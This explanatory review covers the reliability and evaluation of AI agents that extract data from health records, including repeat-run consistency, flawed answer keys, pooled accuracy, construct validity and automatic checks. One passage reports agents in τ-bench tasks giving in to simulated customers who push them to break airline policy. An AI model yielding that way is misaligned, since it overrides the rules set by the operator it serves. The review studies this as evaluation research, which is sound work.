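*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, Princeton University, 2026) reports the broadest test of repeated runs. It covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents did 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve web browsing and working with files, and 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them. Each agent did every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.

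The study divides reliability into four dimensions, borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

| Dimension | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps and cost about the same |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rephrases the task |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results |
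| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm results |

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety has a separate score, because an average could hide a rare but catastrophic failure.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for all models, which often failed on tasks they had solved in another run. The agents tended to use the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models know more ways to approach a task.

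Most models still performed well when the researchers made tools fail or changed data formats. The small models in the MedToolFault experiments did much worse with faulty tools, although the faults and tasks were different. Rephrasing the tasks was a bigger problem. GPT-4o wrote five versions of each task with the same meaning, and some models did noticeably worse on them. A hospital that rewords a field definition should therefore test the agent again, even if the meaning hasn't changed.

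After each task, the agent rated its own confidence. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude. The agents' ability to tell their successes from their failures had improved less steadily. Rabanser and colleagues measured this ability by pairing each success with each failure and counting how often the success had the higher confidence. That rate rose on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

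An agent that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but a reviewer can't use its confidence to choose which answers to check.

The study has several limitations. Neither benchmark involves patient records, and the study used only 26 tasks from τ-bench. It tested only one agent design on each benchmark, so other designs might be more or less consistent. An LLM judge scored safety. Running the agents at temperature zero removed a major source of variation, so agents that run at higher temperatures may be less reliable than in this study.

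Two imperfect models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in reliability. If a model always fails on the same identifiable tasks, users can avoid giving it those tasks, but they cannot do this if its failures change from run to run. One objection to measuring reliability separately is that a sufficiently capable model would also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfectly accurate agent, which would also be perfectly consistent and could truthfully report full confidence every time, but they reply that current models are far from perfect accuracy.

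The reply is convincing at the accuracy record agents have reached so far, but the objection becomes stronger as accuracy rises. If average accuracy is *a*, outcome consistency is at least (2*a* − 1)<sup>2</sup>, which is 0.36 at the Munich agent's accuracy of about 80% but 0.96 at 99%. The reply also depends on someone knowing which tasks the agent fails on. A hospital would have to compare the answers of the steady agent above with a reference standard to find the 100 bad records.

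### Three runs of a physician's task

*PhysicianBench* measures repeatability on long clinical tasks. Its 100 tasks come from real cases in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for advice, and they use altered versions of real Stanford records. An agent has to search the record, interpret what it finds, enter orders and write a note, which takes 27 tool calls on average. The orders go to a working FHIR server, so the benchmark can check whether they were created. Twelve models attempted every task three times, and a run counted as a success only if the agent completed the whole task.

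Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single run, and Pass^3 is the share of tasks that the model completed in all three runs. The last column, calculated from these two figures, is the chance that if one run succeeded, the other two did as well.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass^3 | Other two runs also succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 28% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 18% | 57% |
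| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 18% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.7% | 13% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.0% | 9% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 18.7% | 6% | 32% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 17.0% | 5% | 29% |
| MiMo-v2.5-Pro | 16.7% | 6% | 36% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 13.7% | 2% | 15% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 8.7% | 1% | 12% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 6.0% | 3% | 50% |
| Grok-4.20 | 5.3% | 1% | 19% |

GPT-5.5's Pass^3 is about halfway between the roughly 10% (0.463<sup>3</sup>) expected if it had the same chance of success on every task and the 46.3% expected if it always succeeded on the same tasks. The better models were generally more repeatable, but the percentages at the bottom of the table are based on very few successes.

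These rates understate how reliable agents are at extraction, because a single missing dose or follow-up plan can fail a whole task. Only 12.4% of the failed checkpoints concerned finding data in the record, while about half concerned clinical reasoning. Some of the variation may come from the grading, since LLM judges scored part of the work.

### The same order, five times

A success rate can also stay the same while an agent's behaviour changes. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) therefore compared what agents tried to write to a record, as well as whether they passed. They used 50 tasks from MedAgentBench, a benchmark built on a FHIR server. Two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, did each task five times at each of two temperatures, 0.05 and 0.7, for a total of 1,000 runs. Both models were quantised to four bits, meaning that their numbers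 were stored less precisely to save memory.

In this study, an "order" is anything the agent tries to write, including a blood pressure reading. A group is five runs of the same task by the same model at the same temperature, and an ordering group is one in which the agent issued an order in at least one run.

| | Qwen, 0.05 | Qwen, 0.7 | Llama, 0.05 | Llama, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering groups | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
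| Orders differed in any way | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Some runs issued no order | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Orders went to different addresses | 3 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Clinical content differed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Pass or fail verdict changed | 0 | 0 | 8 | 21 |

With Llama at a temperature of 0.7, the orders differed between runs in all 43 ordering groups. In 28 of them, the difference affected clinical content, such as a code, a measured value or a dose. In one task, the patient's blood pressure was 118/77. One run entered "118/77" under the code for systolic pressure (the higher number), another entered 118 under the code for diastolic pressure (the lower number), and a third entered 77 under the diastolic code. A registry agent could make the same kind of mistake when it puts a correctly read value into a coded field.

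In 22 of the 43 groups, all five runs failed the benchmark even though the orders differed. Someone who looked only at the pass/fail results would have thought the agent's behaviour was stable.

MedAgentBench also never carries out the orders. It only checks that each order is in a format the software can read, then reports success to the agent. Its developers disclosed this shortcut, which they took because resetting the server after each change would take about 90 seconds. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested its effect by sending the same order to two addresses that the agents had used on the real server software. The server created the order at one address and rejected it at the other. In the benchmark, an agent that used the wrong address would have received a success message and had no reason to try again.

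These rates do not generalise to large models. The two models are tiny by current standards and passed only 18% to 31% of runs. No group passed all five runs while changing the clinical content of its orders, so the study shows that weak agents fail inconsistently but does not show whether capable agents vary when they succeed. The tasks also come from only five templates, and a newer version of MedAgentBench gives agents tools that avoid some of the address and formatting errors. Quantisation alone does not explain the results. When the researchers reran Qwen at 0.7 with eight-bit numbers, its orders still differed in 12 of 22 ordering groups, compared with 10 of 20 before.

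### Repeated extraction from the same text

Copying a stated value is much more repeatable than deciding what to do. Bellibatlu and colleagues also sent the same two models single prompts, repeating each prompt 20 times. With sampling, prompts about treatment or the most urgent action produced 14 to 20 different texts. A prompt asking for one laboratory value from a note produced one answer from one model and three from the other. At temperature zero, other traffic on the server sometimes changed the wording of the open-ended answers but never the laboratory value.

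Answers can vary more when an agent classifies text. In *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation*, a model labelled clinical details in knee replacement patients' cases three times. The overall scores were similar, but any two runs agreed on only 95.1% to 96.6% of 408 labels. *All Models are Wrong, Some are Annotated* found a similar rate of disagreement with GPT-5.2, which labelled about 4.6% of files in biomedical data collections differently when run again. Changing the prompting strategy raised the disagreement to 8–9%.

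A stable overall score can hide such changes. The Munich agent's worst run of ten scored 77.8%, only about two points below its average. But two runs that each get 22% of questions wrong could miss the same questions, or entirely different ones totaling 44%. Only comparing individual answers can show how much the errors overlap.

The timing of the repeats also matters, because runs spread over several days can reveal changes to the model or the server that runs in a single afternoon would miss. *The Transformative Potential of Large Language Models in Mining Electronic Health Records* processed the same 250 clinical reports ten times over ten days. *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes* repeated its prompt once a day for five days.

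Even a low rate of change per field affects many patients when the form is long. If each of the 74 fields in the Essen lymphoma form had an independent 1% chance of changing, about half of all patients would have at least one different value after a second run. At 4.6%, the rate for GPT-5.2's file labels, 97% of patients would have at least one, and the average would be 3.4 changed fields per patient. Values stated in the record would probably change less often, but progression dates and treatment tables could change more often because the agent has to search for the evidence first and may find a different document each time.

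## Why can a high accuracy score mislead?

An accuracy score is the number of correct answers divided by the number checked, so it depends on which questions the study asked, how many fields should have been blank, and whether the answer key is right. It measures individual values, but a doctor or researcher may need the whole record to be right. Even a correctly measured score may come from a test that has little in common with a hospital's own work.

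### Easy questions can hide hard ones

In August 2026, Matheson and colleagues published the full results of their work on US heart registries. After the three-patient pilot, they tested the model on 232 registry questions for 25 patients at a second hospital. Some questions did not apply to every patient, so this produced 4,214 observations. Two certified abstractors independently answered each question before seeing any of the model's output. They agreed about 98% of the time and resolved their disagreements by discussion.

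Abstractors had decided in advance which documents the model would receive for each group of questions, and the model answered each question once, without searching. The system was therefore not an agent, which would also have had to find the documents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the more complex questions, and Claude Haiku 3.5, an older and smaller model, answered the simpler ones.

In the heart registry, accuracy was 89.6% when every observation counted equally, but 84.0% when each of the 232 questions counted equally. The first figure is higher because accuracy was better on questions with more observations. The 157 questions with at least 20 observations averaged 91.5%, which means that the other 75 averaged only about 68%. Suppose a model correctly determines whether a patient has diabetes for 98 of 100 patients, and correctly identifies the cause of a complication for 5 of the 10 patients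 who had one. Its pooled accuracy is 103 out of 110, or 94%, but the average of the two questions is 74%.

Before the test, the abstractors sorted the questions into six categories by how much ambiguity and clinical reasoning each involved. A second reviewer sorted a tenth of the questions and chose the same category for 92% of them. The table covers the 157 questions with at least 20 observations.

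| Category | What the question asks for | Questions | Mean accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication or event flag | Whether the patient received a certain drug or had a certain event around the procedure | 62 | 96.1% | 78–100% |
| Binary clinical presence | Whether the patient has a condition, such as diabetes | 41 | 94.9% | 68–100% |
| Administrative | Details to copy, such as the patient's sex | 18 | 93.7% | 48–100% |
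| Laboratory or physiological value | A number, such as weight or haemoglobin | 10 | 90.1% | 72–100% |
| Clinical interpretation | A judgment from several sources, such as the reason for the procedure | 22 | 76.6% | 12–100% |
| Event timing | The right date or time when sources may conflict | 4 | 62.0% | 20–88% |

The figure for event timing comes from only four questions. The model gave the right arrival time for 5 of 25 patients (20%), while accuracy on the other three questions averaged 76%, about the same as for clinical interpretation. For three of the four questions, the model received the entire record instead of selected documents, so the amount of text may partly explain the lower score for event timing.

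Category scores also hide differences between fields. Whether a patient has had a heart attack is a yes-or-no question, but the model was right only 68% of the time, partly because records mix confirmed heart attacks with ones that patients reported themselves. A validation report should therefore give the accuracy of each field as well as each category.

The model had instructions to decline when it was not confident, but it declined for only 43 of the 4,214 observations. Even on event timing, it declined in less than 5% of cases.

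The scores may be low because the hard questions have no single right answer. Matheson and colleagues doubt this, because the abstractors agreed 98% of the time. But that figure is also pooled. The four timing questions account for only about 100 of the 4,214 observations, so the abstractors could have disagreed on most of those 100 and still reached 98% overall. The team did not record agreement by category and acknowledges that the many easy questions raise the total. Two of the four researchers work for Carta Healthcare, the company that ran the study, and the other two advise it.

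Pooling had a similar effect in Essen, where dates made up only 8% of the values. If the agent had got every date wrong, it would still have scored about 90% overall. A survival study depends on the date of death or last follow-up, the agent's weakest date field, so the overall accuracy of 96.5% is almost no help to the people running one. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) shows the same pattern across 60 extracted variables, with accuracy above 90% for most but lower for dates that seldom occur in the records, such as fracture dates.

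### Blank fields count as correct answers

Based on the figures Çinar-Koraş and colleagues report, 2,795 of the 7,326 fields in the Essen study should have been blank. A program that left every field blank without opening any records would have scored 38% overall and 75% on the number fields, many of which apply only to some patients.

The blanks raised the Essen agent's overall score by only about two points. Of the 4,531 fields that should have had a value, it returned an accepted one for 4,279, or 94.4%. Blanks matter more when an event is rare. If 5 of 100 lymphomas change into a more aggressive type, a system that always answers "no" is 95% accurate but finds none of the five.

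In *FHIR-AgentBench*, about 24% of the questions have an empty answer because the record contains nothing that matches, so a program that always reported finding nothing would get them right. Lee and colleagues kept these questions because the same thing happens in practice. They tried five agent designs with o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, and two did worse than that program would, answering only 20% and 22% of all questions correctly.

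### Most records contain at least one error

If each value has a probability *a* of being right and errors are independent, all *n* values in a record are right with probability *a<sup>n</sup>*. With the 74 fields and 96.5% accuracy in Essen, that probability is 0.965<sup>74</sup>, or about 7%. The physicians corrected nothing for 7 of the 99 patients, also about 7%.

The match is partly luck, because the fields were not equally difficult. Ten of the 74 fields accounted for 182 of the 253 rejections. Using a separate acceptance rate for each of those ten fields and one average rate for the rest lowers the prediction to between 5% and 6%. Errors that cluster in the same patients raise the share of clean records, because fewer of the other records contain errors. With only 99 patients, the true share could be from about 3% to 14%.

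The median record needed two corrections and the worst needed 13. Under the same rough model, the accuracy for each value would have to be 99.1% for half of all records to have no errors, and 99.93% for 95% of them to have none.

Because the errors are concentrated in certain fields, the hospital could have staff fill in the ten worst fields by hand. The other 64 would then contain 71 errors across 99 patients, and roughly half of the patients would have none. But an error count doesn't measure how serious the errors are, and in Munich the agent's errors were serious more often than the oncologists' disagreements were.

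### Answer keys contain mistakes

If an answer key is right 95% of the time, a perfect agent scores 95%, and an agent that repeats some of the key's mistakes can score higher. A team at Amazon found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Leaving out the flawed tasks noticeably raised the accuracy scores of all their agents. It also made the agents appear better calibrated, because an agent that is confident and correct looks overconfident when the key is wrong.

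A separate audit by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, found flaws in a similar number of tasks, 25 of the 50, including 20 that the Amazon team had also flagged. In nine tasks the answer key conflicted with the airline's written policy, in eight the instructions were ambiguous, and in eight the database or the grading was faulty. Removing these tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies an average of less than 2% on the flawed tasks alone.

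Part of that increase may come from how Kirgis and colleagues looked for errors. They began with tasks that almost every agent failed and asked only whether a failed run should have passed. This method can find answer keys that are too strict but not ones that accept wrong answers, so the corrections can only raise the score. However, they checked every flagged task by hand, and the overlap with the Amazon list makes it unlikely that they were just discarding hard tasks.

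*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) gives an example from a later version, τ²-bench. A customer asks the agent to cancel two flight reservations and give the total cost of any other upcoming flights. Two reservations remain, at $402 and $306, and the agent correctly reports $708. The agent also takes all five expected actions, but the benchmark records a failure because the answer key requires "1628", a total that includes the cancelled flights.

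Maintainers do not always find such mistakes when they revise a benchmark. *SALUS* (2026) checked a random sample of 200 tasks from BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries, and found errors in 68. BIRD's maintainers changed 21 of those tasks in a November 2025 update and left the other 47 unchanged. *FHIR-AgentBench* also derives its answers from database queries, so it may contain similar errors, although Lee and colleagues reviewed the questions and answers as they built it.

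Expert answers to questions about patients can be wrong too. In the Munich agent's worst run, the haematologist who reviewed the mismatches for Moll and colleagues found 50 of the agent's answers correct or defensible. Accepting them would raise the share of correct answers from 75% to 86%. As with the airline tasks, rechecking only the mismatches can't lower the score. The Essen study had no fixed answer key, but its physicians saw the agent's answers first, which may have influenced them.

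Sometimes the answer key is right but the grading software makes a mistake. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) found in *Medmarks*, a collection of 30 medical benchmarks, that models could choose the right option in a multiple-choice question and still be marked wrong because of how they wrote it. Small models had this problem most often, but even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt asked for a short answer. Warner and colleagues rewrote the grader to accept the letter, the text of the answer or both.

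### How MedAgentBench filled up

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score too close to the maximum to be told apart. MedAgentBench, a set of 300 tasks on a simulated record system, came close to saturation within about 18 months of its release in January 2025. At release, the best of 12 models completed 69.67% of the tasks. A later version with a revised scaffold (the prompts and tools around the model) reached 91.0%, and 98.0% with a memory that keeps information from earlier tasks. *Cura 1T* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reported scores for newer models in July 2026.

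| Model and set-up | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, original scaffold | 69.67% |
| GPT-4.1, revised scaffold | 91.0% |
| GPT-4.1, revised scaffold and memory | 98.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.7% |
| Cura 1T | 94.0% |
| Cura version tuned for this benchmark | 97.3% |

In Chen and colleagues' set-up, GPT-4.1 with the revised scaffold did better than GPT-5.5, a much newer model, so the score depends on the scaffold as well as the model. The 300 tasks fall into only ten categories, which means a memory of earlier tasks may help more here than it would with the varied requests in a hospital.

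Actava AI built the medical model Cura 1T from Kimi-K2.6. Cura 1T leads Claude Opus 4.8 by one task out of 300, but each score is uncertain by about three points in either direction. The tuned version gained its last two tasks because the team fixed a bug in the test software, not because of further training.

Much of Cura's improvement came from learning to format entries. Kimi-K2.6 often chose the right clinical action but sent an entry that the record system rejected because a field was missing or a code was wrong. The team kept the benchmark's tasks out of the training data but used the model's failures on them to decide what to train next, and its scores to decide which versions to keep. After several rounds, the benchmark was no longer an independent test of that model.

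A model that scores high on MedAgentBench can still do poorly on other tasks in a record system. GPT-5.5 completed 89.4% of the tasks in MedAgentBench but only 46.3% of those in *PhysicianBench*, which are longer and more complex. Both benchmarks use altered records from Stanford.

*FHIR-AgentBench* was also much harder for the models of its time. Its 2,931 questions come from a collection that more than 200 healthcare professionals contributed to, and the answers come from real US hospital records. The best agent used o4-mini, could search repeatedly and run Python code, and answered 50.0% of the questions correctly. The same design scored 44% to 47% with three other models. OpenAI released o4-mini and GPT-4.1 in the same week of April 2025, so the gap between 50% and 98% has more to do with the tasks and scaffolds than with the models' age.

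The 50% needs the same scrutiny as the high scores. An LLM judge graded the answers, and people agreed with it on 97% of 500 samples. When it was wrong, it was too lenient about as often as too harsh. But Lee and colleagues limited every model to 32,000 tokens at a time, far less than current models can handle. Overall scores also hide large differences between types of question. Without Python, the o4-mini agent that could search repeatedly scored 20% overall, but 97% on questions about diagnoses, 5% on medications and less than 1% on measurements such as laboratory results. One likely reason for the low score on measurements is that the agent's search tool fetched all of a patient's measurements at once, which could easily exceed the token limit.

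A benchmark can use questions from clinicians and still be a poor test of record extraction. The questions in *FHIR-AgentBench* cover coded entries but not clinic letters or scan reports, where an agent would have to look for the progression date in the lymphoma example.

### Does the score track the real task?

Psychologists have dealt with a similar problem since the 1950s, because they cannot measure depression directly. A questionnaire has construct validity if there is evidence that its scores reflect what it is meant to measure. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) argues that medical benchmarks need the same kind of evidence, and that hospitals can provide it by comparing benchmark scores with performance on real records.

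They tried this with MedQA, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. For each question whose answer was a drug or a diagnosis, they found ten real patients whose doctor had written that answer in the plan. They tested whether a model that did well on the exam questions also did well on the matching patients.

| Model | MedQA | Real cases | Real cases matching questions it got right |
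|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% |

Across the seven models, the correlation between exam scores and accuracy on the real cases is close to zero. Llama 3 came sixth on the exam and first on the real cases. GPT-4's accuracy on the matching patients rose only from 28% to 29% when it had answered the exam question correctly. The last column would be close to 100% if the exam were a good guide to performance on real cases.

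Alaa and colleagues also compared the content of MedQA with that of real notes. MedQA has a larger share of questions about diagnosis and a smaller share about treatment, and its case descriptions contain far fewer medical concepts. They also leave out most of the irrelevant detail that a model has to ignore in a real record.

The experiment has weaknesses. GPT-4 often gave no answer for the real notes, which lowered its score for reasons that may have little to do with medical knowledge. Only the exam offered a list of options. Matching cases by diagnosis was also rough, because two patients with the same diagnosis can differ greatly in how hard they are to diagnose. Seven models, all now old, are too few to show that exam scores are useless. But the results are enough that anyone who uses an exam score as evidence about real patients should have to justify doing so.

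Agents with similar benchmark scores can also differ in ways that matter in practice. In 13 of the sound τ-bench tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the airline's policy. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in as Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though their pass^5 scores were similar.

A hospital could run a similar check for record extraction by testing several systems on a public benchmark and on a sample of its own records. If the systems rank differently on the two, the benchmark is a poor basis for choosing a system.

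### What standard benchmarks are still good for

Standard benchmarks allow comparisons that no single hospital could make. Warner and colleagues ran 61 models on their open collection, and anyone can repeat the tests or add a new model. Few researchers have access to a working hospital, and a study there takes much longer. Alaa and colleagues accept this argument and expect benchmarks to remain the easiest way to evaluate new models. They propose that hospitals test public benchmarks against their own records and publish only the results, so no patient data has to leave the hospital.

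Critics reasonably argue that a fixed benchmark goes out of date as drugs and patients change, and that researchers should measure whether a model improves clinical decisions. But a trial of clinical decisions is too slow for choosing among dozens of models or checking every software update. A hospital has less reason to rely on a public benchmark if it already has abstractors and only wants to know how one agent performs on its own registry form.

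The strongest argument for benchmarks is that they catch regressions, changes that make a system worse. In one round of training, Chen and colleagues tried to correct Cura's medical reasoning, and its score on MedXpertQA, a set of 4,450 difficult exam questions, fell from 56.9% to 54.1%. A later round produced reasoning so long that the model sometimes never finished, and the score dropped to 44.0%. The team discarded both versions, and could do so without knowing whether exam questions resemble clinical work, because the model had scored higher on the same test before the change.

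A saturated benchmark can still help detect faults introduced by an update. MedAgentBench can no longer separate the best models, but a fall from 94% to 80% after an update would be a clear warning. However, an unchanged score cannot rule out a new fault in a task the benchmark leaves out, such as dating the progression of a lymphoma.

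## Which automatic checks catch errors, and which miss them?

When an agent fills in real forms, nobody has the correct values yet, so software has to find suspicious ones using only the record, the form and the agent's own output. A good check flags most of the wrong values and few of the right ones, because every false alarm takes up a person's time.

### Rules for single values

The easiest checks to run are fixed rules. The examples here use the invented lymphoma patient, whose disease first progressed on 12 September 2023 and whose second-line treatment began on 6 November.

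| Rule | An error it catches | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Type: the field needs a full date | "11/2023" | Any full date that is wrong |
| Range: albumin must be plausible | 38 g/dL, when the report has 38 g/L | 3.8 g/dL instead of 3.3 |
| Unit: the form accepts only certain units | A value with no unit | The right unit with a misread number |
| Date order: first progression comes after diagnosis and no later than second-line treatment | 15 November 2023 | 6 November 2023 |

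These rules test whether a value is possible, but many wrong values are possible too. If the agent records the treatment start date as the progression date, the answer passes every rule in the table. The date-order rule can also flag a correct date, since some patients change treatment because of side effects and progress later. Sending a flagged value to a person is therefore safer than deleting it.

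A rule can also catch some omissions. Every patient has either a date of death or a date of last follow-up, so that field should never be blank. A rule against blanks would be useful in Essen, where this was the weakest date field.

### Fields that contradict each other

Extracted values can contradict each other even when each is plausible on its own. *Deep reflective reasoning in interdependence constrained structured data extraction from clinical notes* (Huang, Nezafati and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from bowel cancer surgery, in which a model reported that the tumour reached the edge of the removed tissue but also that it was 0.3 cm from the closest edge.

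In this system, the model fills in the form, then checks its answers against each other, the source text and medical guidelines. It revises any answers that conflict and repeats the check until nothing changes or it reaches the maximum number of rounds.

| Task | Model | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancer, eight category fields (F1) | Llama 3.3 | 0.828 | 0.911 |
| Bowel cancer, four number fields (accuracy) | Llama 3.3 | 0.806 | 0.895 |
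| Ewing sarcoma, staining pattern (accuracy) | GPT-5.1 | 0.870 | 0.927 |
| Lung cancer, primary tumour category (accuracy) | Llama 3.3 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Lung cancer, lymph node category (accuracy) | Llama 3.3 | 0.885 | 0.948 |
| Lung cancer, overall stage (accuracy) | Llama 3.3 | 0.680 | 0.833 |

The lung cancer results come from 100 pathology reports. The overall stage follows from the tumour category, the lymph node category and whether the cancer has spread to distant organs. If errors in the two categories were independent, both would be right in about 75% of reports before the review and 84% after it. The stage was right in only 68% before and 83% after, so part of the gain probably came from correcting stages that didn't match the model's own categories. Ordinary software could make those corrections with a lookup table.

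Consistent answers can still be wrong. In one bowel cancer report, the model overlooked the tumour's distance from each end of the specimen and named the wrong section of the bowel. It repeated the mistake when it reviewed its answers, probably because it did not understand the anatomy well enough. In 24 of the 217 bowel cancer cases, one or two fields kept switching between two values. A hospital could have a person check such fields. The bowel cancer scores leave out cases whose reference answer was "cannot be determined", so they don't show whether self-review makes a model fill in fields that should stay blank.

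### Notes against tables

Software can also compare a value from a note with the coded entries, but the two often disagree even when the agent has made no mistake. In *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators compared 105 US hospital notes with the tables for the same patients. Of 8,042 items in the notes, 2,195 (27%) were inconsistent with the tables, with rates of 42% in discharge summaries and about 16% in physicians' and nurses' notes. An agent that copied the discharge summaries perfectly would therefore trigger many warnings.

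Simple matching checks whether the same number or drug appears in both the notes and the tables. It can't check a statement such as "blood pressure improved after fluids", which requires a series of readings and the time of the infusion. It also raises false alarms, because notes mention past illnesses and future plans while the tables mostly cover the current hospital stay. Kwon and colleagues built a system that first labels each item as past, current or planned, then checks only the current ones.

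A mismatch doesn't show which source is wrong, and two notes may agree only because one is a copy of the other.

### Citations and second readings

If an agent returns a quotation with each value, software can confirm that the quotation appears in the cited document. This catches invented quotations but not real ones that answer a different question. Some systems therefore have a model read the cited page again.

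*EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tested this on publications of prostate cancer trials. Each publication is a single document, so it is easier to search than a patient record. The system fills in 133 fields per publication using Qwen3.6-27B, an open model. One agent reads the whole publication and another searches it. A third extracts the values itself, then compares all three answers and chooses the final one. A verifier reads the cited page and works out its own answer before comparing it with the agent's. Otherwise it might approve a number that appears on the page but belongs to a different treatment group.

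The verifier reproduced 98.9% of the values, but the system's accuracy was 91.7%. One reason for the gap is that the verifier checked only values the system had returned, while the accuracy score also counted fields the system wrongly left blank. The verifier also used the same model as the agents, so it could misread a page or a field definition in the same way. The searching agent alone scored 92.3%, so the extra steps didn't make the system more accurate.

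A verifier that rereads only the cited document can't detect that the agent chose the wrong document. Suppose the lymphoma agent returns November and cites the clinic letter. The letter does contain the quotation "progression 11/2023", so a verifier that rereads it would give the same answer. The evidence against that answer is in the scan report, which the verifier never opens. The Munich reviewers likewise found that citations often supported answers that differed from the reference.

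A citation also can't prove that nothing is missing. A passage about one drug doesn't show that the patient took no others, and a blank field has no passage to cite. In *EviSearch*, an agent that leaves a field blank must list the pages it read, which at least lets a reviewer see which pages it didn't read.

The system sent a field to human review if the first two agents disagreed or the verifier couldn't reproduce the value. These fields made up 15.6% of the total and contained 40% of the errors. If a reviewer corrected all of those errors, accuracy would rise to 95.2%, compared with 93.0% for reviewing the same number of fields at random. Both accuracy figures are calculated, since no reviewer did this work, and a real one would miss some errors.

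If the reviewer also checked every field that both agents left blank, accuracy would reach 98.0%, but the queue would grow to 63.4% of all fields. About a third of the lost accuracy therefore came from fields that both agents left blank. Claude Opus 5 graded all the answers, so the exact figures depend partly on its judgments.

Ahuja and colleagues also tried a version that rejected any value the verifier couldn't reproduce, but 53% of the rejected values were correct. A failed second reading is a good reason to check a value again, but automatically deleting every value that fails would remove many correct ones.

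### When "insufficient evidence" is right by luck

An agent that searches badly can still be right when it reports that the record doesn't contain the answer. *PatientFlowSynth* (Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent searched well or got lucky. It uses several versions of each chart for 225 synthetic patients, so the same question, such as whether a patient received a vaccine at a certain visit, can have four different answers.

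| Entries in the chart for that visit | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| A completed vaccination | Supported |
| A vaccination marked "not done" | Refuted |
| Neither | Insufficient evidence |
| Both | Conflicting evidence |

The test scores the answer, the citations and the search separately. Citations are sufficient if the cited entries alone lead to the correct answer, even if the agent answered something else. A search is complete if it returned every matching entry. An agent can cite one entry to show that a vaccination happened, but it needs a complete search to show that there is no entry.

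In the main experiment, the questions asked about a "completed" visit, while FHIR marks such visits as "finished". GPT-5.6 Luna did 3,600 tasks with and without a hint about this difference. The hint raised the share of fully correct tasks from 40.7% to 51.3%. But in the 900 tasks where the correct answer was "insufficient evidence", correct answers fell from 49.2% to 29.3%, even though sufficient citations rose from 71.4% to 97.0%.

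The likely explanation is that some of the earlier answers were right by luck. Without the hint, the agent found the right visit in only 661 of the 900 tasks. When it found no visit, it could answer "insufficient evidence" and be right without seeing the relevant entries. With the hint, it found the visit every time but often misinterpreted the entries. In the 661 tasks where it found the visit both times, the share of correct answers barely changed. The researchers did this analysis after seeing the results, but two models in a follow-up showed the same pattern.

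A registry agent with a broken search could likewise score well on fields that should be blank. A hospital can guard against this by accepting a blank only if the logs show a search that covered the right patient, period and type of entry and returned every match. This works for coded entries but not for letters, because no search is guaranteed to find every way a doctor might describe progression.

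Clear definitions also help. In a test on edited charts of 74 real patients, Luna correctly answered "insufficient evidence" in only 1 of 148 cases. When its instructions explained how each status affects the answer, it answered all 148 correctly.

### Confidence scores and agreement

In selective prediction, software accepts a value if its confidence score is above a threshold and otherwise sends it to a person. Coverage is the share of values it accepts. Suppose an agent extracts 1,000 values and gets 100 wrong.

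| | No threshold | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted values | 1,000 | 800 | 500 |
| Coverage | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| Errors among accepted values | 100 (10%) | 32 (4%) | 5 (1%) |
| Values sent to a person | 0 | 200 | 500 |
| Errors among values sent | – | 68 (34%) | 95 (19%) |

At the lower threshold, a person reviews about three values for each error found. Raising the threshold to 0.95 adds 300 reviews but finds only 27 more errors, or about one for every 11 reviews. The 1% error rate is based on only five errors in 500 values, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 2.3%. The team should choose the threshold on one set of records and measure the error rate on another.

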